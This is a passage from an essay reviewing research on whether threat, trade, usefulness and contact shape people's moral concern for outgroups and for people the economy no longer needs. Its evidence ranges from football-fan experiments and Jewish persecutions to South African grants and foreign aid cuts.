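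Those groups existed only in the laboratory, so their members had little reason to hate each other. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including the bitter rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke, and ran a second study with supporters of political parties. They quote a Schalke fan who called Dortmund fans "just bad people". Still, participants were generally reluctant to harm their opponents. Greater enmity made participants more likely to withhold help that would have cost them nothing, but not more likely to do harm.

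The exception was a political outgroup whose moral convictions opposed the players' own. Players were more willing to harm this group, which fits the idea that symbolic threats can matter as much as material ones. Context can also reduce hostility. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (Weisel, 2015) found that when players first played a version in which they could help the other group, how strongly they identified with their own group no longer predicted whether they would later harm the other one.

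These choices involved modest sums, and the football fans knew that only six of them would receive any money. According to Weisel (2020), earlier research with the game also presented it as an individual choice. People may be harsher when they think they are acting for a group. Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch, who studied natural groups with neutral or hostile relations, call it an open question whether favouritism reflects more concern for one's own group, less for the other, or both.

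Still, withholding help seems to be common, while paying to hurt people is rarer and depends more on who they are. This is reassuring if the other group can look after itself, as in the game, where players who receive no help keep everything they had. But a population that relied on an elite for food and housing could lose everything if the elite merely declined to help.

### Does war make people more generous?

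War is among the most severe threats people face, and its effects may last for years. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to cooperate more afterwards, for example by taking part more in community life and behaving more generously in experimental games.

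Part of this pattern could arise because the people who experienced violence already differed from those who didn't. For example, an armed group might target active community members, or less cooperative people might leave. The reviewers considered such explanations and still found the general pattern persuasive. If they are right, severe threat does not simply make people selfish.

Much of the research measured cooperation within a village or community, where the people who benefit are neighbours rather than outsiders. A person who digs wells with her neighbours may feel nothing for the people who attacked them. Bauer and colleagues found some indication that war especially strengthens loyalty within groups, and warned that greater cooperation might not bring wider peace. This fits the earlier experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, where war made participants more egalitarian only towards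 their own group.

In *Violence, Empathy and Altruism*, by contrast, Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse found that Liberians who had suffered violence in their own civil war took in more of the refugees who arrived from Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and 2011, and showed less bias against refugees from other groups. Having been in danger may have helped them imagine what the refugees were going through. But these refugees hadn't attacked them, so the finding doesn't show that suffering makes anyone more generous to an enemy.

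Both findings may be right. Someone could come to care about victims because of past danger and still stick with her own side when she faces an enemy. If so, someone who has never been in danger might lack one of the experiences that make strangers' suffering vivid. This would apply to an elite that grew up behind automated security, although we can't infer from studies of war survivors how such people would behave.

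### Concern that lasts

Moral standing lasts longer than anything these experiments measure. A player who gives a stranger €20 can refuse the next time, but a refugee with a legal right to shelter can claim it even from an official who dislikes her. The war studies follow people for years, but they mostly record how people treat one another, not which rights they would enforce.

Private concern and legal standing can also respond to threat at different speeds. After a terrorist attack, voters might accept a law that lets the police detain foreigners without trial, even though most still care about foreigners as much as before. The law could outlast the fear, because the people it affects can't vote and repealing it is nobody's priority. Threat would have reduced foreigners' legal standing without shrinking most voters' moral circles, and the return of safety alone would not restore that standing.

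## Do trade and mutual dependence widen moral concern?

In the Robbers Cave experiment, the two groups of boys made peace when they needed each other's help. Trade can make that kind of need part of everyday life. Buchanan and Powell think chances to cooperate with outsiders can counterbalance signs of threat, so people might treat an outgroup well even if they have some reason to fear it. But trade goes beyond strategic reciprocity only if merchants come to be decent even to people who will never buy from them.

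### From good business to fairness

Suppose a potter sells at a market a day's walk from home. She could cheat strangers by selling them cracked pots, since they won't see her again, but if most sellers did this, buyers would stop coming. Markets with honest sellers attract more trade, and the people who trade there do better. Other people copy these traders, and parents teach their children that decent people don't cheat strangers.

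In an essay published by Evonomics, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that people in many small-scale societies can keep a good reputation by treating relatives, regular partners and social superiors as custom requires. But markets work well only if strangers who may never meet again can trust each other to be fair. The market integration hypothesis holds that people who depend more on markets are therefore fairer to strangers in general. Psychologists and economists call this fairness to strangers "impersonal fairness".

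The potter's honesty could be pure calculation up to a point. It becomes a moral norm when she feels bound by it even when nobody would find out if she cheated. This is still less than full moral concern, since she might charge every customer the same price without caring whether any of them had enough to eat.

### Dividing a day's wage

Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists tested the hypothesis with money games in small-scale societies around the world. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

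The first round of research, published in 2001, covered 15 societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Offers tended to be higher in societies that relied more on markets and in those where people gained more by working together. The gains from cooperation probably explain Lamalera's high offers better than markets do, because its people hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules.

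In a second study, published in 2010, the team measured market integration more precisely, as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. It also added two games. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse the offer, so people can't be offering money just to avoid a refusal. In the other game, a third player can pay to punish someone who divides the money unfairly. Across the three games, people offered roughly 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money for each additional 20 percentage points of calories that their community bought. At that rate, people in a village that bought 70% of its calories would offer about 5 to 9 more coins out of 100 than people in a village that bought 20%.

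That is a modest difference, and it may not be due to markets alone. Fair-minded communities may attract traders, and people who use cash every day may have learned what others expect in exchanges involving money. The other player in these games was an anonymous member of the same community, so the results don't show how people treat members of other groups.

### Lost letters in Italy

The sociologist Delia Baldassarri, in *Market integration accounts for local variation in generalized altruism*, tested whether the pattern also holds within a rich country and extends to an outgroup. Her team dropped 5,980 sealed and stamped letters in 188 Italian communities and counted how many of them passers-by posted. Some letters were addressed to people with Italian names and others to "Mohamed Hassan", a common name among immigrants from North Africa. The passers-by didn't know anyone was studying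 them, so they had no reason to pretend to be tolerant.

People posted 29.6% of the letters to Italians and 30.4% of those to Mohamed Hassan. They posted only 5.8% of the letters to members of parliament, so they did distinguish between some recipients. People posted a larger share of the letters in places with more market activity, which Baldassarri measured in five ways, including economic growth between 1871 and 1951, the share of people in the workforce and the ratio of private to public jobs. After she controlled for broad region, four of the five measures still predicted the share posted. Where people posted more of the letters to Italians, they also posted more of those to immigrants.

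Baldassarri does not claim to have shown that markets caused the difference. Her finding that people returned 37.8% of letters in the north of Italy and 18% in the south also fits poorly with *Was Banfield right?* (Aassve 2021), which reports an online experiment with a representative sample. The experiment found no systematic difference in how northerners and southerners treated people whose origins they didn't know, except that northerners were more trustworthy. Southerners may therefore care about strangers as much as northerners do, but trust the post less or be less used to posting other people's letters.

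Posting a letter also takes almost no effort, so someone might do it for an immigrant and still vote to deny him housing. Similar experiments in Northern Ireland and Sweden did find discrimination. Baldassarri suggests that a history of conflict may explain cases like Northern Ireland's. If she is right, markets may produce fairness towards outsiders only where people have not learned to see them as enemies, and the effect of trade would depend on low threat rather than substitute for it.

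### Dice in Greenland

When studies compare places, something other than trade may explain the difference. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, instead compared people within the same villages in Greenland, where some residents live largely by hunting and fishing and others work in shops, offices or schools. An earlier version in Agneman's *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (2020) describes how the experiment worked.

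Each of 543 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, which paid from 10 kroner for a one to 60 kroner (about nine dollars) for a six. Honest reports should average 35 kroner, so a much higher group average shows that some people lied, but not who. Some participants learned that whatever they didn't claim of the 60 kroner would go to another person in the survey, others learned that it would go to someone from their own town or settlement, and the rest weren't told where it would go.

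Participants reported an average of 39 kroner when they were told nothing about where the money they didn't claim would go, and 38.7 when it went to an unspecified person, but only 35.1 when it went to someone from their own community. People were honest when lying would hurt a community member. This difference came from those who got at least half of their food by hunting, fishing, gathering or sharing, who reported 6.9 kroner less when a community member would lose out. People who bought most of their food reported honestly whoever would get the money.

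The result fits the market integration hypothesis well, because people in the market economy treated a stranger as honestly as a neighbour. But the "stranger" was another participant in a survey of Greenland, not a member of a disliked group. People who cared more about outsiders may also have chosen jobs where they would meet them. To address this, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco used the size of people's birthplace and whether their parents came from small settlements to predict who would enter the market economy. The estimates were in the same direction but too imprecise to settle the question.

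### Folk tales and railways

Modern markets came with schools, police and television, any of which might have made people fairer. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. The stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities put more emphasis on trust, helpful behaviour and values that apply to everyone. These stories also featured more guilt and shame, which might keep people honest when nobody is watching.

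Groups near historical trade routes, or in areas with varied ecology and so more to exchange, also had more of these themes. Enke treats this as tentative evidence that trade shaped morality. But traders also carry stories, so a tale about kindness to strangers might reach a village on a trade route without changing how anyone there behaves. Neighbouring groups also share folklore, so, as in the disease studies, they are not all independent tests.

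In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke adds that societies with looser ties among relatives also tend to apply moral rules more universally. If people with looser family ties both trade more and trust strangers more, some of the apparent effect of markets may be due to family structure.

The expansion of American railways helps show whether trade changes people's values, because a new line could connect a county to distant markets for reasons that had little to do with the values its residents already held. Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz studied such changes in market access between 1850 and 1920. Marginal Revolution's *Markets, Culture, and Cooperation in 1850-1920 U.S* (2025) quotes their finding that better access to markets increased tolerance and trust in people generally, and shifted cooperation away from relatives. Migrants to places with more trade adapted quickly, especially if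 they were exposed to commerce. This is some of the better evidence that trade causes these changes, though it comes from a draft working paper.

### The mouse and the patient

Critics have long argued that markets corrupt people. A 2013 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech seemed to confirm this. Participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters actually spared or gassed them as participants chose. Of those who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for €10. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

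But people deciding alone chose only once, whereas the market ran for ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. Their participants chose between taking up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and having 60 francs donated towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India, rather than between money and a mouse's life. The table shows the share of people willing to take 10 francs or less instead of the donation.

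| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing a single individual choice with ten rounds of trading reproduces Falk and Szech's gap almost exactly. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Repetition did make a difference, partly because of how the researchers classified people. Like Falk and Szech, they used each person's lowest price in any round, so someone who chose the donation nine times and took a small payment once counted as willing to take it. When they used each person's median price instead, the shares after ten rounds were 57.1% for individual choice and 56.6% for the market. Some people may also have felt that one generous choice entitled them to a selfish one later.

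Bartling and colleagues stress that their results do not rule out that markets sometimes erode morals. Seeing what others do may affect people's choices more than trading itself does. In a large experiment with a varied sample of Germans, Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) found that most participants refused trades that would cause real-world harm to others, and that a significant share made their decision depend on what other people did.

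These experiments also test something different from the games in small-scale societies and the dice in Greenland, because the mouse and the patient had nothing to offer and no part in the bargain. Markets give people a reason to be fair to anyone who might be a customer or supplier, but the potter loses no business if her kiln poisons a stream that only strangers drink from. Even in a single round, when the market had no corrupting effect, about two in five people would accept 10 francs or less to leave the patient without the donation. Markets might therefore make people fairer to possible trading partners but no fairer to those who have nothing to trade.

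### When a minority is useful

Historical cases are a harsher test of whether usefulness protects people, because minorities have often specialised in work that the majority needed. The political economist Saumitra Jha studied Hindus and Muslims in South Asia in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013). In medieval ports, Muslims gave local Hindus access to trade across the Indian Ocean. Muslim merchants from many countries met on the pilgrimage to Mecca, which Hindus could not join.

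Jha counted Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 and found that towns that had been medieval ports were about five times less prone to them than other towns, even though their populations were more mixed. He attributes this to each group providing something the other could not copy, and to the groups having ways to share the gains. A merchant's network of contacts was also hard to steal, because a mob could burn his warehouse but couldn't take over his relationships with traders in Arabia.

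Jews in medieval Europe often supplied credit and trade, but their position was insecure. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, rumours spread that Jews had poisoned the wells, and many towns massacred or expelled them. In *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (2019), the economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama compared cities and found that those that lost more of their people to the plague were less likely to persecute Jews. They argue that the survivors in these cities had greater need of anyone with useful skills. In support of this, they found that among cities with similar death rates, persecution was less likely where Jews were important to the economy, and more likely where people were readier to believe the rumours about wells.

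The link with death rates has other possible explanations. A devastated city may have found it harder to organise a massacre. And in some places, including Strasbourg, townspeople killed the Jews before the plague arrived, so they can't have been reacting to local plague deaths. The comparison by economic role is better evidence. But many cities killed Jews despite their usefulness, so usefulness at best reduced the danger.

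### Losing the role

Before the Protestant Reformation, Jews had an advantage in moneylending because the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest and Jews were more likely to be able to read. In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (2019), the economists Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali argue that Jews lost this advantage in areas that became Protestant, where more Christians could now become moneylenders. They followed more than a thousand German cities over about 600 years, recording persecutions and the publication of anti-Jewish books. After the Reformation, both became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

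Martin Luther's writings against Jews, rather than economic competition, could explain some of this. But the change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders, as we would expect if former customers had become competitors. On this reading, centuries of doing business together had not created enough goodwill to protect Jews once Christians could replace them.

A minority's economic role can also put it in danger while others still depend on that role. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), economists Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya examined anti-Jewish pogroms in the Russian Empire and its successor states between 1800 and 1927. Many Jews there worked as moneylenders and grain traders. Crop failures led to pogroms only during political turmoil, and the violence occurred where Jews dominated these occupations.

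What local Jews did for a living mattered more than it should have if people had simply blamed Jews for every misfortune. Grosfeld and colleagues propose that in calm times lenders and borrowers expected to keep dealing with each other, so a lender could wait for repayment after a bad harvest and a borrower had reason to keep him safe. Turmoil made future dealings doubtful, so the lender became mainly someone to whom people owed money they did not have, and attacking him was a way to escape the debt.

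In Jha's ports, Muslim merchants brought in wealth from overseas that Hindus could share, whereas a lender's profit came directly from his neighbours. Being useful seems to protect a minority best when others cannot easily replace it or seize what it has, and when both sides expect to need each other for a long time.

### After the exchange ends

None of this would worry a minority much if people who learned fairness through trade stayed fair without it. In a review for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Enke describes an emerging consensus that differences in how universally groups apply their morality are partly "economically functional", because morality evolved to support cooperation in production. If so, moral norms might weaken when they no longer support production, though perhaps only after generations.

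American migrants adapted quickly to commercial places, which suggests that adults can learn new norms fairly quickly. It's less clear how quickly they lose them. A shopkeeper who moves to a remote farm may go on treating strangers fairly for the rest of his life, but his children will grow up without seeing him do business with strangers. A proper test would follow people who moved away from markets as well as towards them.

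Jha's ports are the best evidence that tolerance can outlast the trade that produced it. Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of overseas trade about two centuries before the riots he counted, yet between 1950 and 1995 the old ports were still only about half as prone to riots as other towns. But the advantage had shrunk by then, and Hindus and Muslims still depended on each other. Jha finds that local institutions that grew up around medieval trade still affect which jobs people do and which organisations they join. The tolerance may therefore have survived because exchange continued in new forms, rather than because people had come to value each other for their own sake.

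Hostility can last for centuries. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death were more likely than other towns to attack them again in the 1920s, and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. Openness to outsiders may have weakened the old hatred, but newcomers may also have replaced the descendants of the people who held it.

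None of these cases fully shows what happens when exchange stops altogether. When German Jews lost their advantage as lenders, they became rivals of Christian lenders, so competition might explain the hostility better than their lost usefulness does. People replaced by machines would not be competing with the machines' owners. The owners might have no reason to attack them, but would also have none of the everyday dealings through which, according to the market integration hypothesis, people learn to be fair to strangers.

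## Can people lose moral standing because they do not matter, without being feared?

People can suffer from neglect as well as from hostility. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, robbers beat a traveller for his belongings and leave him for dead. A priest and a Levite then see him and walk past, though they don't hate him or want anything from him. Lillehammer's *Who Is My Neighbour?* begins with this story and treats indifference as a vice that takes several forms, which differ partly in how sensitive they are to the condition of their object. For example, the indifference of someone who has never heard of a famine differs from that of someone who reads about it and ignores it.

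### Outside the scope of justice

The psychologist Susan Opotow studies moral exclusion, which means treating people as though fairness and moral rules do not apply to them. In *Moral exclusion and injustice*, Opotow (1990) writes that others see the excluded as "nonentities, expendable, or undeserving". Calling someone undeserving is a judgment against them, but a person seen as a nonentity may have done nothing that anyone objects to. Opotow accordingly traces exclusion to a lack of connection between people as well as to conflict, and she counts both mild discrimination and genocide as exclusion.

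*Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion* (2011) separates applying a harsh moral principle to people from applying none, both of which researchers had called moral exclusion. A minister who cuts prisoners' rations because he thinks criminals deserve to go hungry is an example of the first. An example of the second is a minister who closes a remote clinic without ever asking whether this is fair to the patients. Someone could argue with the first minister about what prisoners deserve, but would have to get the second to consider whether the closure is fair.

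Research on layoffs suggests that this kind of exclusion is ordinary. In *Justice seems not to be for all*, Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia describe a study by Joel Brockner in which workers who kept their jobs cared less about whether the layoffs were fair if the people dismissed were not their peers. Relief at keeping their own jobs can't explain the difference, because all of these workers had kept theirs.

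### Who would protect a beetle?

In 1993 Opotow published an experiment on three possible causes of exclusion: conflict, dissimilarity and lack of usefulness. The potential target of exclusion was a species of beetle. Few people have strong feelings about a particular beetle species, so she could largely decide what participants knew about it.

In Opotow's experiment, as Lima-Nunes and colleagues describe it, participants read one of two versions of a textbook article about a beetle. In one, the beetle pollinated plants and killed pests, a benefit worth $1 billion a year. In the other, it destroyed crops and ate stored grain, costing $1 billion a year. Opotow also varied how badly people needed the land where the beetle lived. Participants were more willing to protect the beneficial beetle and to apply considerations of fairness to it. They included the beetle in their scope of justice only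 when conflict was low, meaning that the human need for its habitat was questionable. Seeing the beetle as similar to themselves made no difference on its own, but it was associated with inclusion when conflict was low.

The experiment is limited evidence about uselessness. The beetle's economic value differs by $2 billion between the two articles, but neither describes a beetle that is merely useless. The crop pest is also a threat, so participants may have excluded it because of the harm it did. A third article, about a harmless beetle with no economic value, would have separated the two explanations. People might also exclude an insect for a reason that would not lead them to exclude a person.

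In *Predicting Protection* (Opotow, 1994), 432 high-school students allocated a resource to a beetle and answered questions about their scope of justice, meaning those to whom they thought they owed fairness. The beetle's usefulness strongly influenced how far the students protected it, but it did so directly rather than by bringing the beetle into their scope of justice. This looks like strategic reciprocity, because the students protected a useful beetle whether or not they thought they owed it fairness. They might therefore have stopped once it was no longer useful.

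By contrast, students who saw the beetle as needy were more likely to include it in their scope of justice, which in turn made them more protective of it. This is mildly encouraging for people without work, who would be needy almost by definition. But students who already cared about animals may have been quicker to notice the beetle's need.

### Exploiting people or wanting them gone

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1999), in *Foundations of Class Analysis*, distinguishes exploitation from other economic oppression. In both, a privileged group benefits by excluding others from productive resources, such as land. Exploiters also take the product of the excluded people's labour, so they need those people. Other oppressors do not need the people they exclude, and might gain if those people disappeared.

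Suppose the villagers on an estate harvest crops worth 100 a year to its owner, who spends 30 on feeding them. He would lose 70 a year if they left. If a machine took over the harvest, he would save the 30 by driving them out, and could also plant crops where their houses stood. But if the villagers lived on bare rock and fed themselves, he would neither gain nor lose if they left, and he might forget they were there. Wright's categories don't cover this last case, because the owner isn't keeping the villagers from anything he wants for himself.

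Wright argues that exploitation also gives workers some power, because they are "conscious agents, not robots" and always keep some control over how hard they work. Employers must therefore pay for supervision or win workers' consent. In *Marxist class analysis*, Wright applies the distinction to European settlement. Settlers took the land in both South Africa and North America. In South Africa they depended on Africans as farm workers and later as miners, but in North America they did not rely on Native Americans' labour, which he argues made genocide a feasible response to resistance.

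The anthropologist Patrick Wolfe drew a similar contrast. As *World Turned Outside* summarises his work, settler colonies seek land rather than labour, so they are organised around eliminating native societies, not exploiting them. Karl Marx noticed, according to Monthly Review, that British colonists in North America offered the same price for a scalp as for a prisoner. A colony that wanted workers would have paid more for the prisoner. But colonists offered these bounties during wars, when they also feared the people they were targeting, so the killings are poor evidence that people are in danger when they are useless but not feared. The killings fit a narrower claim, that needing people's labour is a reason not to kill them and the colonists lacked that reason.

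Being useful often failed to protect people. When the Herero rebelled in 1904 in German South West Africa, now Namibia, the governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying them, partly because the colony needed their labour. But General Lothar von Trotha, who replaced him as military commander, tried to annihilate them, and most of the Herero died. Caribbean sugar planters depended entirely on enslaved workers, but not on any particular worker, and many worked them to death while slave ships could supply replacements. Valued economic roles also failed to protect some minorities when others could replace them.

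### People whom the economy bypasses

Several social scientists have argued that the economy already has no need for large numbers of people, like villagers whose harvest is now done by a machine. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that the misery of being exploited was nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. In the 1990s the sociologist Manuel Castells described a shift from exploitation to "structural irrelevance". He argued that global networks of finance and production can bypass whole regions and city districts whose people have few skills to sell and little money to spend.

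Zygmunt Bauman, another sociologist, argued in *Wasted Lives* (2004) that modernisation constantly produces people for whom it has no place. Europe once sent many of them to colonies in lands it wrongly treated as empty, but no such lands remain. Bauman also thought it significant that people now speak of redundancy as well as unemployment, because calling workers redundant implies that they are surplus rather than waiting to return to work.

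The anthropologist Tania Li argued in 2010 that companies and governments in much of rural Asia wanted people's land but not their labour, and that factories did not hire those who lost their farms. She asked who would keep such people alive, and why. Marxists had traditionally seen the unemployed as a reserve whose presence keeps wages down, which would give employers a use for them, but Li thought there were now too many of them to serve that purpose.

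Li compared India with Indonesia. In India, campaigners for a right to food had won public programmes. In Indonesia, the army and its allies had massacred the organised left in 1965, and landless poor people had few defenders. If Li is right, the difference depended much more on whether anyone could press poor people's claims than on how useful the poor were.

This literature describes a danger better than it measures it. A street vendor or rubbish picker may have no employer, but she still sells things that others want. Castells expected irrelevance to spread, yet the share of humanity in extreme poverty has fallen from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth. This is largely because Asian economies, above all China's, put hundreds of millions to work, which is consistent with the view that usefulness improves people's lives. But life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa also rose by about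 ten years between 2000 and 2019 without a comparable industrial boom. One reason was HIV treatment, much of which foreign governments paid for.

### Grants for people without work

The anthropologist James Ferguson found a different response to unneeded labour in southern Africa. Mines and farms there once recruited workers aggressively but later needed far fewer. Governments did not abandon the people whose labour was no longer needed. When Ferguson published *Give a Man a Fish* in 2015, South Africa was paying monthly grants to about 16 million people, roughly 30% of the population, which cost more than 3% of national income. Namibia and Botswana also paid pensions to elderly citizens whether or not they had contributed.

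Ferguson thinks these payments point to a new basis for claims on society, which he calls a "rightful share". On this view, a citizen can claim part of the country's wealth as one of its owners, whether or not they are useful, much as a shareholder receives a dividend without working for the company.

South Africa's grants were less generous to unneeded workers than the total suggests. They went to elderly people, disabled people and those caring for poor children. Able-bodied adults without work generally got nothing in their own name until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government introduced a payment of 350 rand a month, about $20. The payment was well below the official estimate of what a person needed to spend on food.

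Votes are an obvious explanation for South Africa's grants, since recipients and their relatives make up a large part of the electorate. The country's history partly supports this. The state began paying pensions to Black South Africans in 1944, when almost none of them could vote in national elections, but it paid them far less than white pensioners. It equalised the rates only in 1993, the year before the first election open to everyone. The vote seems to have mattered more for the size of the pensions than for their existence. But employers still relied heavily on Black workers in 1944, so their usefulness could explain the earlier payments.

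Eswatini, where the king holds most of the power and political parties cannot contest elections, introduced an old-age grant in 2005. Courts have also protected people who couldn't vote. In the *Khosa* case of 2004, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not deny grants to permanent residents from Mozambique just because they were not citizens. The constitution promises "everyone" access to social security, and the judges held that this included permanent residents.

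Votes therefore do not fully explain these cases, but some form of pressure remained in every one. The courts could enforce *Khosa* because a democratic government obeyed them. Fear may also have contributed, since the government restored the lapsed 350-rand payment within days of deadly riots in July 2021. All of these states also still depended on human taxpayers, officials and police.

### Foreign aid as a test

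Foreign aid tests concern for people with much less leverage. A woman in Malawi who needs HIV drugs doesn't frighten many taxpayers in Ohio, but they don't depend on her work either, and she can't vote in their elections. If safety and wealth were enough to make people generous towards distant people, she should be among those who benefit.

The American HIV programme PEPFAR, which began in 2003, has helped many people like her. The US government estimates that it has saved about 25 million lives. The programme is hard to explain by fear or need, though some officials argued that the epidemic threatened international security.

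But aid has always been a small part of rich countries' spending, and it has recently fallen fast. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that aid from its main group of donors fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. Aid fell from 0.34% of these donors' combined national income to 0.26%, or $174.3 billion. At those rates, a household with an income of $50,000 would have given $170 in 2024 and $130 in 2025. South Africa, a much poorer country, was spending more than ten times the 2025 share of national income on grants for its own people.

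Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2025* (2026) reports that 26 donor countries cut their aid. The United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the fall, according to Malay Mail (2026). Eurodad (2026), a network of debt and development campaign groups, reports that the OECD expects aid to fall by a further 5.8% in 2026.

Estimates of the effects are alarming but uncertain. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that deep cuts to American aid could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20 million. They first estimated how many deaths American aid had prevented, by comparing countries that received more of it with countries that received less, but these countries may also have differed in other ways that affected deaths. The projection also depends on how much of the money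 other donors, or the countries themselves, replace.

Hellenic Aid's *Preliminary Official Development Assistance (ODA) Levels in 2025* lists only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) as giving more aid than the United Nations target of 0.70% of national income. All four are rich and safe, as the luxury-good hypothesis predicts, but so are many of the countries that missed the target. Security may therefore allow a country to be generous, but it is evidently not enough to make it generous.

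### What else aid pays for

Aid is an imperfect test of concern for distant strangers because donors often want something in return. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59% when it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. A seat makes a country's vote more useful to the United States but doesn't make its people poorer. Eurodad complains that donors are now diverting more aid to strategic and commercial ends. Official aid totals also include some of the money that donors spend on refugees in their own countries. The totals therefore overstate how much donors give out of concern for distant strangers.

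Low aid doesn't prove indifference either. Some people think aid props up bad governments, and others believe they owe more to their compatriots. Many are misinformed about how much is spent. In a 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, respondents guessed on average that foreign aid took up 26% of the federal budget, when it was about 1%. Someone who believes this might want to cut aid and still want to spend more on it than the government does.

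The reasons politicians gave for the recent aid cuts had little to do with danger from the recipients. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said spending had to make America safer, stronger or more prosperous. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid to pay for defence, mainly because of Russia. Threat played a part in the British decision, but it did not come from the people who lost the money.

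### When there is no alarm

Buchanan and Powell's theory explains much less about how people treat outsiders who show no sign of danger. Ancestral bands had no dealings with people a thousand miles away and could not have known whether they were starving, so natural selection could hardly have favoured a particular response to their hunger. Buchanan and Powell could class aid recipients as "social parasites", who take without contributing, but then dependence would count as a threat, and no population living on support could count as unthreatening, however safe its supporters are.

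Neglect is also harder to correct than unfounded fear. A government can show that a rumour about a minority is untrue, but people who ignore a famine may not believe anything false about its victims. In laboratory games, players were more willing to withhold help than to pay to do harm, and withholding help does not require any particular belief about the other side.

Attention to a group may then matter more than reassurance that it poses no threat. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The other news meant that fewer Americans heard about the victims, who were no more threatening than at other times.

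## Does living apart from the poor change what the rich think and support?

People who live, shop and send their children to school away from the poor may know little about them, even in the same city. If Americans neglect disaster victims partly because they hear less about them, separation could also lead the rich to neglect the poor at home. One remedy would be to bring rich and poor together, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about when meeting outsiders makes people like them better. Nearly all their evidence concerns race, religion, disability or age rather than class.

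### The contact hypothesis

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups have equal status in the situation, share goals, cooperate, and meet with the support of authorities, law or custom. The boys at Robbers Cave met most of these conditions when they worked together on shared goals. A banker and the woman who cleans his office may meet every evening, but he can have her dismissed and they never work on anything together. Allport expected little good from casual encounters, and warned that without deeper engagement, "the more contact the more trouble".

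Some of the best early evidence comes from a 1951 study of public housing by Morton Deutsch and Mary Evans Collins. They compared projects in Newark, which put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, with projects in New York, which assigned flats regardless of tenants' race or preference. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours than those in Newark did.

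*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. People who had more contact with a group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.21, so contact and prejudice shared about 4% of their variation. The correlation was stronger (−0.28) in studies where participants had no choice about contact, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because tolerant people seek out more contact. It was also stronger in programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions (−0.29) than elsewhere (−0.20). Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential.

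They also checked for publication bias, which arises because studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Most of the checks were reassuring, but one reduced the estimate of the overall link to almost nothing. The kinds of group they compared did not include class as a separate category.

In a later and much stricter review, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) counted only experiments that assigned face-to-face contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Across the 27 they found, contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, enough to make a typical person who had the contact less prejudiced than about 65% of those who did not. But larger studies found smaller effects, and the average was only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had committed in advance to a plan for analysing their data. Those three studies are a reason to distrust the higher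 figure, though they are too few, and the kinds of contact they tested too different, to show that contact never works. Paluck and colleagues also found no experiment on racial or ethnic contact that included anyone over 25, so we know least about people old enough to run companies and governments.

### Friends on the pitch, strangers in the city

Contact matters much more for policy if it changes how people treat strangers from the other group. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) tested this with amateur footballers after the Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes. Mousa randomly assigned each Christian team in a two-month league three extra players who were either all Muslim or all Christian.

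Christians with Muslim team-mates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were also 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the league ended.

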